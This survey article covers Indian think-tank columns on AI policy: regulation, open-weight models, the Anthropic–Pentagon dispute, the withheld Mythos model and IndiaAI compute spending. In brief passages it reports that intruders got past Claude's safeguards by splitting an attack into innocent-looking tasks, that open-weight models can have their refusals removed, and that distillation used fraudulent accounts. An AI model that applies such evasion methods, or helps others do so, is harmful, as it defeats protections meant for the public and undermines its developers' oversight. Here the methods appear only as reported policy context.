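# Takshashila Institution scholars' newspaper columns on technology and AI

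## Who writes, where, and for whom

The Takshashila Institution is a public policy research and teaching centre in Bengaluru, the south Indian city where much of the country's software industry is based. Its staff write often in the Indian press, and their regular subjects include artificial intelligence, the chips it runs on, and the contest between the United States and China over both. They often discuss how far India should regulate AI, what the government should buy with the public money it spends on AI, and how a country that makes neither the leading models nor the leading chips should respond when others restrict the supply.

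### The institution

The Takshashila Institution describes itself on its home page as an independent, non-partisan and non-profit centre that advocates "freedom, openness, tolerance, pluralism and responsible citizenship". According to its *Milestones*, a group of bloggers who wrote on foreign affairs and economic policy started a magazine, *Pragati*, in April 2007, and several of them founded the institution in mid-2009. They named liberty and open markets among its values, and promoting India's national interest among its aims. The institution began teaching soon afterwards, and teaching is now half of its work. It offers a 12-week certificate and a 48-week postgraduate programme, mostly for people who already have jobs.

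Open markets and the national interest can conflict, especially in technology, where a government may want a domestic industry that the market would not build. In much of their writing on AI, the staff try to reconcile the two.

The philanthropist Rohini Nilekani gave the centre an early grant in 2009, and Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies' *The Takshashila Institution* still describes it as a current grantee. The Takshashila Institution's *Welcome to Takshashila* sets out a five-point code of conduct, which requires everyone associated with the centre to put India's national interest first and to keep personal opinion distinct from the institution's. An opinion article is therefore evidence of its author's views, and the centre has no position on AI that every writer endorses.

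Most of the technology writers belong to the Takshashila Institution's *High-Tech Geopolitics Programme*, which studies technology "from an Indian national interest perspective". It covers AI, semiconductors, strategic minerals, advanced computing and open technology (open-source software and hardware, open data and open standards). In AI, it looks for opportunities for India along what it calls the value chain, which runs from data and computing power through models to applications.

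### The writers

Nitin Pai, Takshashila's co-founder and director, is the best known of its columnists. He studied electrical engineering and then worked on technology policy for the Singapore government. In *Where I overstate my case, exaggerate my achievements*, he recounts playing a small part there in deregulating telecommunications. Between two spells in government, he sold satellite and undersea cable capacity for SingTel, the Singapore telecoms company. He writes on the same page that individual liberty, free markets and reason are the best prescription for a just society.

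Pranay Kotasthane, the deputy director, chairs the High-Tech Geopolitics Programme. He joined Takshashila in 2014 after working on chip design for mobile processors. His books include *When the Chips Are Down*, on the geopolitics of semiconductors, written with Abhiram Manchi. He also co-writes a newsletter, *Anticipating the Unintended*, and co-hosts *Puliyabaazi*, a podcast in Hindi and Urdu.

Bharath Reddy, an associate fellow, spent 12 years building software for 4G base stations, the radio equipment that mobile phones connect to. He now works on AI governance, open-source technology and telecommunications, and teaches a course on the politics and policy of AI, according to his Takshashila Institution profile. Shobhankita Reddy, a research analyst, trained as a computer science engineer and worked in venture capital, investing in young technology companies, according to her profile.

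Arindam Goswami, a staff research analyst, ran backend engineering at the streaming service SonyLIV before he moved into policy. His Takshashila Institution profile lists interests including AI, research funding, supply chains and "technology denials", in which one state tries to hold back another by refusing it technology. Lokendra Sharma, also a staff research analyst, works on cybersecurity, internet governance and nuclear affairs. His profile mentions a weekly newsletter, *Beyond Citations*.

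Anwesha Sen manages part of the certificate course in technology and policy and has a master's degree in human rights and international politics. Her Takshashila Institution profile also lists research on AI governance, but in the newspapers she writes mostly about data centres and the electricity they need. Adya Madhavan, a research analyst with a degree in history and international relations, covers military technology and ethics, according to her institution profile.

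Five of the eight scholars trained or worked as engineers before they turned to policy. None of their profiles lists a law degree or a career in AI research. An engineering background is useful for writing about supply chains, costs and what chips can do, but less obviously so for the legal detail of regulation or technical disputes about the safety of advanced models.

### One columnist and many op-eds

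People in India often call any signed opinion article a column. Strictly, a column is a writer's regular slot in a newspaper, and an op-ed is a single article that an outside contributor offers and an editor accepts. By that definition, Pai is the only columnist among Takshashila's eight technology writers.

Pai writes two regular columns, one in English and one in Marathi. The English column, The Intersection, appears fortnightly in the business daily *Mint*, according to his Takshashila Institution profile. Pai explains on his website that the name refers to his method of connecting developments in three or more areas in each article, usually technology, geopolitics, economic statecraft and global policy. His posts there from October 2023 to April 2024 are mostly two weeks apart, which fits the fortnightly schedule. Neither his profile nor his website gives a start date for the column.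 He was in the paper's columns section by the end of February 2021, judging by the time stamp in the web address of *We should not forget the equity dimension of PSU privatization*, his article on selling state-owned companies.

Before his *Mint* column, Pai wrote for Yahoo! India in 2010 and 2011, monthly for *Business Standard* from 2010 to 2017, briefly for *The Hindu* in 2015 and 2016, and then weekly for *The Print*, where he produced more than a hundred articles in two years. He also writes a monthly Marathi column for the newspaper *Sakal*, and is the only one of the eight with a stated outlet in an Indian-language paper.

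AI is a small part of what Pai covers. A mirror of his website has 23 posts from July 2024 to early April 2025, on subjects as varied as paid parking, fighter aircraft and caste. Only one has AI in its title, "Making the most of AI diffusion", from February 2025.

The other seven contribute frequently, but none of their profiles mentions a regular slot, and there is no sign of one in their bylines. Goswami, for example, published about thirty articles, some with co-authors, in a dozen outlets at irregular intervals between July 2025 and June 2026. The closest anyone else at the institution comes to a regular slot is a run of explainers that Shambhavi Naik wrote for *The Hindu* in the winter of 2025–26, often a week apart, but those are about biotechnology.

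### Counting the articles

The Takshashila Institution keeps a running list of its staff's press articles, titled *News*. In July 2026 it had 348 entries, 100 of them tagged "High Tech Geopolitics". That tag also covers minerals, nuclear power and satellites, so titles are a better guide to which articles are about AI. Thirty different articles, published between February 2024 and June 2026, have titles that name AI, an AI company or model, or the chip industry.

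| Outlet | AI and chip articles | Writers |
|---|---|---|
| *The Hindu* | 6 | Bharath Reddy (3, two with co-authors), Goswami, Madhavan, Ashwin Prasad Rao |
| *Moneycontrol* | 6 | Goswami (2), Bharath Reddy (2, one with a co-author), Madhavan, Sharma |
| *The Indian Express* | 5 | Bharath Reddy and Shobhankita Reddy (3 together, 1 each alone) |
| *Deccan Herald* | 3 | Bharath Reddy (2, one with a co-author), Sridhar Krishna |
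| *Hindustan Times* | 1 | Kotasthane |
| *The Times of India* | 1 | Goswami |
| *Mint* | 0 | |
| Elsewhere | 8 | Bharath Reddy (5), Sen, Sharma, Bhumika Sevkani |

*Moneycontrol* is a financial news website and *Deccan Herald* is a Bengaluru daily. The other named outlets are national English-language newspapers. "Elsewhere" includes magazines, news sites and journals such as *India's World*, *Nikkei Asia* and *Economic and Political Weekly*. The *Indian Express* figure excludes a Goswami article whose headline mentions semiconductors and the goods and services tax but is about corruption. Including it would bring the figure to six.

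Bharath Reddy wrote or co-wrote 16 of the 30 columns, so readers who get their impression of Takshashila's views on AI from newspapers are largely seeing his views.

The thirty columns focus much more on AI than on hardware. Three titles mention chips, semiconductors or a chip-equipment maker. Another three are about military AI, and three more, all from the first half of 2026, mention the American developer Anthropic or its model Mythos. AI accounts for under a tenth of the entries on the full list. Pakistan's politics, China's armed forces and the Trump administration take up far more of it.

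The columns seem to have become more frequent, with five of the thirty dating from 2024, nine from 2025 and sixteen from the first half of 2026. Some of that rise is probably due to how the list was kept. It has only 16 entries of any kind for 2024, all written or co-written by Bharath Reddy or Ashwin Prasad Rao, who writes mainly on space. Kotasthane does not appear on it before September 2025, eleven years after he joined.

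The list also includes several articles twice. It has separate tags for "AI" (10 entries) and "Artificial Intelligence" (19 entries), and it gives the programme's name in four forms. It omits Pai's *Mint* column, which is why the table shows zero for *Mint*. The Takshashila Institution's older archive, *Commentary*, also contains newspaper columns. The newer list omits at least one article from that archive, which Sharma and Avinash Shet wrote for *India's World* about a survey of Indian opinion on technology.

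Counting by title also misses articles that bear on AI but do not name it in their titles, so thirty is best read as a minimum. Examples are Sen's two articles of February 2026 on tax breaks and electricity for data centres, and Goswami's "Tech denial strategy needs a rethink" of April 2026.

### Who reads them

Takshashila hopes to develop "better public servants, civil society leaders, professionals and informed citizens", and says its research is meant to influence policy. The choice of outlets fits that aim because they publish in English, the language of India's senior officials, higher courts and large companies, though only a minority of Indians read it.

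Newspapers rarely publish readership figures for single opinion pieces, so it is hard to know how many people read a given article. Candidates for India's civil service examination are one easily identified group of readers. They study the opinion pages of *The Hindu* and *The Indian Express*, and coaching websites summarise articles from both papers for them. An op-ed in either paper can therefore reach future officials while they are learning the standard arguments.

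Journalists abroad also turn to these writers now and then. In July 2025 *MIT Technology Review* quoted Shobhankita Reddy in an article on India's efforts at AI independence; the Takshashila Institution's *Shobhankita Reddy quoted in MIT Technology Review* (2025) reproduces the remark: "Trying to dominate every layer of the stack isn't realistic, even for China." (The stack is the series of layers from chips up to applications.)

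None of this amounts to influence on policy. A summary on a coaching site shows only that an article circulated, and a quotation shows only that a reporter found the author useful. According to the institution's own history, staff presented a paper on space policy in New Delhi a few months before the government liberalised the space sector. That order of events is right, but many others were pressing for the same reform, so it doesn't show that the paper influenced the decision. There is better evidence in biotechnology, where Naik testified before a parliamentary committee on a bill to regulate DNA technology. The same history includes no comparable episode for AI.

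### The terms they use

**Compute** means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Training is long and expensive, and sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Running the model costs far less per use but continues for as long as people use it. Both depend on specialised processors, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones.

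An **open-weight model** is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot take back downloaded copies, which is a large part of the appeal for a country worried about being cut off. The model may still not be fully open, because the developer may keep the training data and code secret.

**Diffusion** means the spread of a technology through firms, public services and households, as distinct from its invention. A country can be weak at inventing AI and still benefit from its diffusion, or the reverse. The word also appears, in a different sense, in the name of the AI Diffusion Framework, a US rule of January 2025, since repealed, that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips country by country. The rule was an **export control**, a law that forbids companies to sell certain goods or knowledge abroad, or to certain buyers, without a government licence.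 The US has used such controls since 2022 to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, and they can also affect other countries, such as India.

The **IndiaAI Mission** is the Indian government's main AI programme. It funds compute that start-ups and researchers can rent at a subsidised price, and it supports Indian models, public datasets and training in AI skills. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a five-year budget of Rs 10,372 crore (about 104 billion rupees, or roughly $1.25 billion at the time). A month before the approval, *Moneycontrol* ran Bharath Reddy's op-ed on the government's computing plan, with the view in its headline that the plan, then priced at Rs 10,000 crore, "needs a rethink".

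## Regulation, open models and warnings of AI danger

Pai (2023) asked why the world's largest AI companies wanted governments to regulate them. His column, *How To Govern The AI Industry Must Be Accorded High Priority*, ran in *Mint* on 14 August 2023. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. Pai suspected a commercial motive behind such requests, and his colleagues expressed the same suspicion in later work.

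### The case against the incumbents

Pai's argument has three steps:

1. The big AI companies describe their products as dangerous and ask for regulation.
2. If they were really worried, they could stop developing those products.
3. They have not stopped, so it is reasonable to suspect that they partly want regulation in order to keep new entrants out.

He supports the third step with a comparison to telecoms twenty years earlier, when established companies spread "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt" so that regulation would protect them from new competitors. Pai had worked on telecoms deregulation in Singapore, on the government's side.

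The second step is weak, because a company that stops does not stop its rivals. Suppose three laboratories each think their race is dangerous but expect the other two to continue. If one withdraws, similar models still arrive a little later, and the company that worried most has lost its influence over their design. A sincerely worried company might therefore carry on. Ajay Kumar makes this point about countries in Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), a column that applies Gandhi's principle of non-violence to superintelligence. He writes that if either Washington or Beijing slows down, the other may surge ahead. Anthropic also stresses in its safety policy how little one company can achieve by slowing down alone, according to Quantilus' *AI Safety Promises Are Changing*.

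A company that cared nothing about the danger would offer this defence too, and it does not cover precautions that a company can manage on its own, such as holding back a single model.

The third step has a different problem. A worried company that cannot stop alone would ask the government to restrict every company, but so would one that wanted to shut out competitors. The request is therefore weak evidence of either motive, and a company may have both. Pai allows for this by writing that the calls for regulation are "partly motivated" by market position. This modest conclusion is probably right, but it leaves open whether the danger is real.

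The kind of rule a company asks for is more informative. A licence for models above a capability threshold, like the one Altman proposed, would spare small start-ups but burden a well-funded challenger trying to catch up. Testing requirements that applied only to the largest developers would fall mainly on the incumbents. Not all the warnings come from companies with something to sell. Kumar quotes Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who accuses both companies of "gambling with our lives".

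Columnists who distrusted the incumbents did not necessarily want technology left alone. In October 2023 the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto". In a reply in Mint, *The techno-optimist's agenda must heed the consequences too*, a columnist who professed faith in free markets and human ingenuity thought the manifesto damaged the cause it was meant to serve.

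### Open models and rules graded by risk

The preference for open technology is older than the argument about AI danger. *Deccan Herald* ran a Takshashila op-ed headlined "Nurturing open source is in our national interest" in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT was released.

*A Pathway to AI Governance*, a November 2023 discussion document by researchers in the Takshashila Institution's High-Tech Geopolitics Programme, extends the idea to AI. It divides the AI supply chain into data, computation, models and applications, and calls for competition at every stage. A newcomer to any one stage may have to compete with a company that operates in all four, such as Google, which has its own chips, data, models and applications.

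They propose a different remedy for each stage. For data, they want a marketplace in which people decide who may use their personal information, modelled on an Indian system that lets bank customers share financial records between institutions. For models, they want governments to support open-source AI with broad research and commercial uses. For applications, they want rules graded by risk, which would require caution where the stakes are high and let people experiment elsewhere.

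The document discusses existential risk only in a short box headed "AI Hype and Doomerism". The researchers describe the threats that Altman and Elon Musk warned about as speculative, and cite unnamed "other experts" who think the real risks are concentrated market power and a lack of accountability. They give no argument against the existential threat. This is a serious gap because the case for open models depends partly on how dangerous the models are.

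The Indian government has broadly supported what Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes as a "pro-innovation" approach. In March 2024, however, it issued an advisory directing companies to get its approval before deploying certain AI models. It dropped the requirement within weeks. Such a permit system illustrates Pai's worry, because a large company can wait for a permit more easily than a start-up can.

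By 2025 the writers were also criticising governments for caring too little about safety. In *Trump's AI Strategy*, an August 2025 op-ed for *Moneycontrol*, Tannmay Kumarr Baid and Bharath Reddy objected that the US AI Action Plan put global dominance ahead of safety. They warned of concentrated markets and weaker regulation worldwide, and recommended open models and interoperable standards to spread the benefits.

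Anthropic had disclosed that attackers used its Claude models in a large cyberattack. A Takshashila Institution blog post that November, *AI Safety is a Market Failure* (2025), treats the disclosure as valuable and unusual. It argues that a company that reports misuse risks lowering its valuation, damaging its reputation and attracting regulators' attention, while competitors that stay silent face no penalty. Companies will therefore disclose too little and spend too little on safety research, since much of the benefit goes to others.

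Pai expects companies to gain by exaggerating the danger of AI, but in the blog post they gain by concealing it. The same company may do both, talking freely about the distant risks of AI in general while saying little about what a customer did with its product last month. The information about customers is more useful to a regulator.

The blog post endorses the voluntary measures in India's AI governance guidelines, including an AI Safety Institute and a database where companies can report incidents without fear of penalties. But if the market punishes disclosure, companies seem to have little reason to report incidents, even without government penalties. Tech Policy Press makes a related objection, citing corruption at the now-defunct Medical Council of India as a reason to doubt that an industry will police itself.

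Copyright raises the same question of who can afford to comply with a rule. In December 2025 a committee under India's commerce ministry proposed a single mandatory licence that would let AI developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed, in return for royalties paid to a central body. Bharath Reddy and Mihir Mahajan responded in *Deccan Herald* on 23 December with "AI and copyright: One license, many problems". Reddy does not think free use is fair to authors either. In a later column he complained that AI companies had trained their models on the work of millions of people without their consent or any payment.

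T K Arun, a former editor at *The Economic Times*, argues against open models. In *Time to Launch Strategic AI Limitation Talks?*, Arun (2025) worries that terrorists could get instructions for producing anthrax and that AI could escape human control. A proprietary system can stop and call for human intervention when it detects a dangerous request, but users can download an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's and remove its safeguards. Arun therefore considers the restraints that only proprietary models allow "not just desirable, but essential".

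He is right about the mechanism. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its parameters, and anyone who has the parameters can adjust them again. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also look for suspicious accounts and close them, which it cannot do with downloaded copies. Rules that are stricter for riskier uses offer little help. They bind the hospital or bank that deploys a model, but someone writing malware on a private computer will ignore them.

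But keeping a model closed only gives its developer the power to restrain it, and the developer may use that power badly or not at all. Arun's own column describes how Grok, a proprietary chatbot from Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler that same month.

### Anthropic, the Chinese labs and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its models by distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said the companies had used resellers to reach Claude, which it does not offer in China, and had scripted long conversations to extract detailed answers.

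Shobhankita Reddy replied in *The Indian Express* on 26 February, under a headline about Anthropic that ended, "But what about its own track record?" In September 2025, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, or around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

Bharath Reddy (2026) took up the same dispute in *AI and the national security calculus*, published in *The Hindu* on 11 March. Anthropic says the Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges. Reddy accepts that they broke its terms of service, but doubts that this is worse than training a model on billions of web pages without permission. He also objects to the coordinated response Anthropic wants from AI developers, cloud companies and governments, because it would strengthen a handful of American firms. Pai makes the same argument about consumer safety rather than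 national security.

Reddy rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. He writes that mathematical models, unlike fissile material, are neither rare nor traceable. He thinks semiconductors are a better comparison because private companies develop AI mainly for civilian use.

Reddy is less convincing on safeguards. Anthropic argued that a distilled model would lack the original's guardrails, and he replies that this argument "collapses" when the American military uses the originals for surveillance or weapons. But contractual limits on military use are separate from a model's refusal to help a stranger make a pathogen. The military's use of Claude does not make a copy without such refusals any safer in private hands.

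The military dispute had begun in late February. According to Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026), President Trump announced that the Department of Defense would no longer work with Anthropic. CNAS's *Anthropic-Pentagon Clash Spotlights the Role of AI in War* (2026) reports that the company had refused to let its systems be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", Anthropic sued, and OpenAI made its own deal with the department. In *The Anthropic–Pentagon Dispute*, Negi notes that the US had more commonly applied the label to foreign companies such as China's Huawei, and describes the dispute as a disagreement over who decides how a powerful model may be used in war.

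Takshashila's staff published three newspaper pieces on the affair in three days. Sridhar Krishna's "AI ethics and state power" appeared in *Deccan Herald* on 10 March, and Bharath Reddy's column followed the next day. On 12 March, the *Indian Express* published a piece by Bharath and Shobhankita Reddy with the question "who sets the terms for AI?" in its headline.

In *The Hindu*, Bharath Reddy argues that corporate guardrails "are not a substitute for governance", because a government can override a company, replace it or press it into compliance. He wants groups of states to commit themselves to human control over lethal decisions, a ban on mass surveillance of civilians, and technical standards that outsiders can audit. He adds that these commitments must apply universally to be effective. The US government, whose conduct prompted the column, would therefore have to sign them.

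The Takshashila Institution blog post *Sooner or Later, Anthropic is Likely to Fall in Line* (2026) treats the dispute partly as competition between AI labs for a lucrative and dependable market. This reading is closer to Pai's, but it doesn't easily explain why Anthropic put that market at risk. A company that was using ethics only as a sales pitch would probably have given way sooner. According to the news digest Best Practice AI, a California judge later temporarily blocked the supply-chain label. The ruling gave Anthropic some protection against the pressure Reddy described, but the courts could not stop OpenAI from replacing it.

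Arun (2026) drew a different lesson in *Trump, Anthropic and the Lesson for India*, concluding that AI companies ultimately serve their own nation's interests and that India should build a state-owned AI company.

### Human oversight of military AI

Adya Madhavan called for limits on military AI before the Pentagon dispute became public. Her op-ed "Military AI and the urgency of guardrails" appeared in *The Hindu* on 19 February. She returned to the subject in *Moneycontrol* on 12 June, and the headline was a call for "meaningful human oversight, not formal approval".

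The war with Iran showed why that distinction matters. CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre on air power, reports that the US military's Maven Smart System generated 3,000 targeting options a day. One team reviewing them all around the clock would have had 29 seconds for each. Under such pressure, people tend to accept what the machine recommends (automation bias), and the officer's approval of a strike becomes a formality. CAPSS also reports that a US missile strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 175 civilians, and attributes it to outdated mapping data. A reviewer with enough time and a second source might catch such an error.

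India's official position is compatible with Madhavan's argument but does not settle it. In its submission to the United Nations on military AI, India calls human judgement and oversight essential and says that any regulation should cover the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. An inspector could check for oversight only if a rule specified how long a reviewer has, what information they see and whether they can refuse without penalty.

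### Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit flaws in software, and withheld it from the public. It gave access to about 50 companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Google but no Indian companies, so that they could repair their systems first.

Pradhan (2026), in a brief for an Indian defence institute, writes that Mythos found more than 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser with no guidance after the first instruction. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 in a similar study and needed human steering for all of them. Engineers can use a list of flaws to fix them and criminals can use it to exploit them, so it matters a great deal who gets it first.

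In March, Bharath Reddy suggested that if distillation was so risky, companies should consider not offering public access. Pai had made a similar point in 2023. Anthropic later did roughly this with Mythos, which by Pai's test ought to count as evidence of sincere worry.

Some people at Takshashila were still suspicious. Goswami, Das and Sharma (2026), in *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, suggest that Anthropic may have restricted the model partly as "fear-based marketing", because foreign customers would later pay a high premium for it. Outside the institution, Prakash (2026), in *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, dismissed the warnings more bluntly. Pai and Reddy wrote neither piece, so nobody has contradicted himself. But if releasing a model shows that a company is not worried, and withholding it shows that the company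 is advertising, then nothing the company does can count in its favour, and the suspicion is not much use for judging the next warning.

Whatever they thought of Anthropic's motives, the Takshashila writers took the threat seriously, and they disagreed about what to do.

| Writers | Advice on Mythos |
|---|---|
| Bharath Reddy and Shobhankita Reddy | Defend Indian systems with existing models, including open-source ones, and train experts to sort the flaws they find |
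| Goswami, Das and Sharma | Secure early access, using the 2,100 or so technology and service centres that foreign companies run in India as leverage |
| Sridhar Krishna | Press for a wider release, with identity checks, tiers of access and limits on certain outputs |

The Reddys' advice, as Goswami and colleagues summarise it, comes from "How India should prepare for the Mythos era" (*The Indian Express*, 29 April). An AI system can report thousands of flaws, most of them minor, and a power company needs people who can tell which ones to repair that night. The advice was also practical. In July, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (IANS, 2026) reported that the government was still negotiating for access to Mythos. India's computer emergency team was testing software with other models, which offered an estimated 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities.

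The Mythos op-ed departs less from the earlier scepticism than its headline might suggest. The 2023 document had called existential threats speculative, and the Reddys could accept a specific, demonstrated danger to banks and power grids without revising that judgement. Their remedy still relies on open models and local skill. Yet the danger also weakens the case for open models, because a model that can defend a power grid can also attack one. Goswami and colleagues acknowledge in a marginal note that malicious actors can use highly capable open-weight models without safeguards, but they still recommend public funding for open-source defensive tools.

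Closed models can be misused too. In the cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, the intruders used Claude, a closed model. According to the Takshashila Institution's blog post on the disclosure, they got past its safeguards by splitting the work into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic could at least detect and report the misuse, which is much harder for a developer whose model runs on other people's computers.

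Goswami and colleagues expected tools equivalent to Mythos to emerge in the US and China within weeks or months. Kumar proposes rules that tighten as a model's capabilities grow, whatever its intended use, much as laboratories take stricter precautions with deadlier pathogens. Open-weight models would have to be tested before release, because developers cannot recall the copies afterwards. A capability threshold would let India keep supporting most open models while holding back the few that could do serious damage. It would also require a regulator able to test models, and the large AI companies would have an incentive to argue for a threshold that suited them.

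## Public money, AI sovereignty and diffusion

If anyone can download a capable open-weight model, a government has less reason to pay for its own. India's government nevertheless wants AI sovereignty, which means the ability to use and shape AI without the permission of a foreign state or company. The phrase covers at least three goals:

- **owning the hardware**, by having chips and data centres in the country or by manufacturing part of the supply chain;
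- **building national models**, which Indian teams train, usually on Indian languages;
- **spreading AI through the economy**, or diffusion, whoever made the model.

These goals compete for the same budget. Pai and Goswami put diffusion first because they expect the gains from AI to go increasingly to the people who apply it. Bharath Reddy focuses on what private investors neglect, mainly open-source AI and research. Sen, who writes about hardware, calls domestic data centres a geopolitical imperative in *Building India's Data Centres* (2025), but she worries mainly about the electricity they need. Outside Takshashila, Konark Bhandari of the think tank Carnegie India argues in *Build, Not Buy* (2026) that India should make hardware the rest of the world needs.

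### Spending where investors do not

In a February 2024 *Moneycontrol* op-ed, *GoI's Rs 10,000 crore plan for a 'sovereign AI' computing infrastructure*, Reddy discussed the government's plan to offer computing as a service to start-ups, particularly in agriculture, healthcare and education. He shared the aim but thought the money would do more good in areas that the private sector does not usually address. Cloud companies already rent out GPUs for profit, but no company has much reason to record thousands of hours of speech in a minor dialect, even though many developers could use the recordings.

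In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) later built on Reddy's finding that compute subsidies take over 40% of the IndiaAI Mission's budget. He argues that computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, and that the money should go to data.

In *Strengthening the IndiaAI mission*, a December 2024 *Deccan Herald* op-ed, Reddy and Panicker proposed that the government instead promote open-source AI, pay for research on AI risks in India, and let the market judge which projects have value. According to the *Deccan Herald* summary, a grant fund would give each project ten times what it raises privately, so a team with Rs 1 crore (10 million rupees) from investors would receive another Rs 10 crore.

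This would spare officials from picking winners, but investors would risk only one rupee in eleven, so they would have little reason to choose carefully. The fund would also put public money where private investors put theirs, whereas the earlier op-ed recommended spending it elsewhere. The two ideas are compatible if the grants are limited to open-source projects, which struggle to attract investors because anyone can use the results for free.

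By April 2025 the government was signing up private companies to supply the compute, and each had to match the lowest bid. In *India's AI compute conundrum* (*The Hindu*), Panicker and Reddy accepted that this would stimulate demand for a while and might prevent a cartel. They reported that some suppliers had undercut the market price by as much as 89%, and the government would pay up to 40% of the remaining cost for eligible users. But they doubted that such prices could last, and they expected bureaucratic hurdles for suppliers and users.

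The following day, the news site *Medianama* published Reddy's "Public Funds, Private Model", about the state's investment in the start-up Sarvam AI. Sarvam was one of the first four companies the government chose to build Indian foundation models, according to Outlook Business' *How India's ₹20,000 Crore AI Mission Could Be a Game Changer*. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other developers adapt. If taxpayers fund one and the company keeps it closed, Indian developers pay for it twice. The Takshashila Institution's March 2026 blog post *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* proposes "public money, public code" as a guiding philosophy, so that any Indian business could build on publicly funded models.

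Kiran Gajendra, a network architect, recounts in ThePrint's *India has built a sovereign AI model. Almost everything underneath is rented* (2026) that Sarvam released two models in February 2026 for anyone to use. That appears to have met much of the demand for openness, but a new dispute began when Sarvam announced that it would also host other developers' open-weight models, several of them Chinese. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan write in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that it is fair to ask why a company with preferential access to GPUs is building a business on foreign models. They mostly blame the government for backing a few champions instead of a wider industry.

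Sarvam's decision makes commercial sense. As Gajendra points out, any Indian model has to compete with free American services and Chinese open-weight releases. Customers who choose a free model still need somebody to run it.

### What the IndiaAI Mission had bought by late 2026

The government earmarked 44% of the mission's budget, about Rs 4,568 crore, for compute. It originally wanted 10,000 GPUs and had assembled almost 40,000 by late 2025. Fourteen private companies won bids to supply them, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Start-ups, researchers and public bodies apply for time on the GPUs through an online portal. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) describes the rules, which include a minimum citation record for researchers.

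| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs available, late 2025 | about 38,000 | Bhandari |
| Average lowest bid | Rs 115 per GPU per hour | Business Standard |
| Price to users | about Rs 65 per hour | Sahdev |
| Users, September 2025 | 144 | Sen |
| Users, February 2026 | just over 300 | Takshashila Institution |
| GPUs in use, February 2026 | 15,114 | Takshashila Institution |
| Subsidy committed by 8 October 2026 | Rs 1,275 crore, in 304 approvals | Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan |
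| Share of subsidy for foundation-model builders | 83% | Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan |
| Share for researchers, students and fellows | 0.8% | Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan |

In February 2026, then, well under half of the GPUs were in use. In October a senior official told Business Standard that there was still "not enough uptake". The government therefore planned to let suppliers sell time to foreign customers at commercial rates, so the suppliers could stay profitable until Indian demand grew. It would buy five years of use in advance for the next 10,000 GPUs. Buying every hour at the earlier average bid of Rs 115 would cost about Rs 5,000 crore, more than the mission's original compute budget, although users would pay some of that back.

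Panicker and Reddy were right to worry about the prices. Suppliers that have to match very low bids need either richer customers or a guaranteed buyer, and the government is now offering both.

The broader claim that the state should leave compute to the market is harder to judge. Two weeks after the official complained of weak demand, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian companies were waiting three to four months for GPUs. The payments company Juspay said it would buy more if it could get them. Investors thought access was now a bigger problem than cost. One robotics founder said industrial chipset prices were swinging by a factor of two or three, which makes Sahdev's prediction of ever cheaper computing seem less certain, at least in the short run.

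The approval rules may partly explain how GPUs could sit idle while companies queued for them. The portal automatically approves requests below 5,000 GPU-hours once a month, but a committee has to review anything larger. A small team with eight GPUs would use up 5,000 GPU-hours in 26 days, while the roughly 4,000 chips on which Sarvam trained its models would take 75 minutes. Some companies also need to own their hardware, so a rental portal doesn't help them.

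*Democratising Compute in India* proposes vouchers that developers could spend with any cloud provider that met open technical standards. In return, developers would have to release the resulting models and datasets. Vouchers would give developers more choice and probably faster access. But officials would still have to decide who got them, and vouchers would not increase the supply of chips during a shortage.

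So far, the evidence is stronger against how the government bought compute than against buying it at all. The subsidies helped produce Sarvam's models, which a count of idle GPUs leaves out. But the committed money has gone overwhelmingly to national models, one of the three goals, and hardly any has gone to the researchers who might have produced the open work that Reddy and Panicker wanted.

### The case for diffusion

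Pai (2025) makes the case for diffusion in *India Can Play a Role in Shaping How AI Diffuses Through Society*, a *Mint* column of 10 February. DeepSeek had just shown that an open-weight model could come close to the best American ones, and Pai argues that anyone with above-average computer skills could now hope to run a model close to the state of the art. Owning such a model would therefore be less of an advantage, and value would move from developing AI to using it much earlier than people had expected.

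Pai compares AI to fire and electricity because it can change every part of the economy. He thinks its benefits compound, so early adopters could stay ahead for a long time. He also thinks public policy can influence how AI spreads, and urges policymakers to consider how India adopts it "as much as how India builds it".

The two halves of his argument are in some tension, because if good models are available to everyone, an early adopter's competitors can download them too. A lasting lead would have to come from something harder to copy, such as local data, trained staff or work reorganised around AI. That suggests public money should go to data and skills before GPUs.

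A year later, Goswami's op-ed in *The Hindu* was headlined "AI's next investment cycle belongs to applications". If he is right, most applications may not need public money. S Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, told Outlook Business that Indian application start-ups were already raising early-stage funding, though later rounds remained scarce (*For Any Indian Foundational AI Model to Succeed, It Must Compete Globally*). By Reddy's test, the state should leave the funding of these start-ups to investors.

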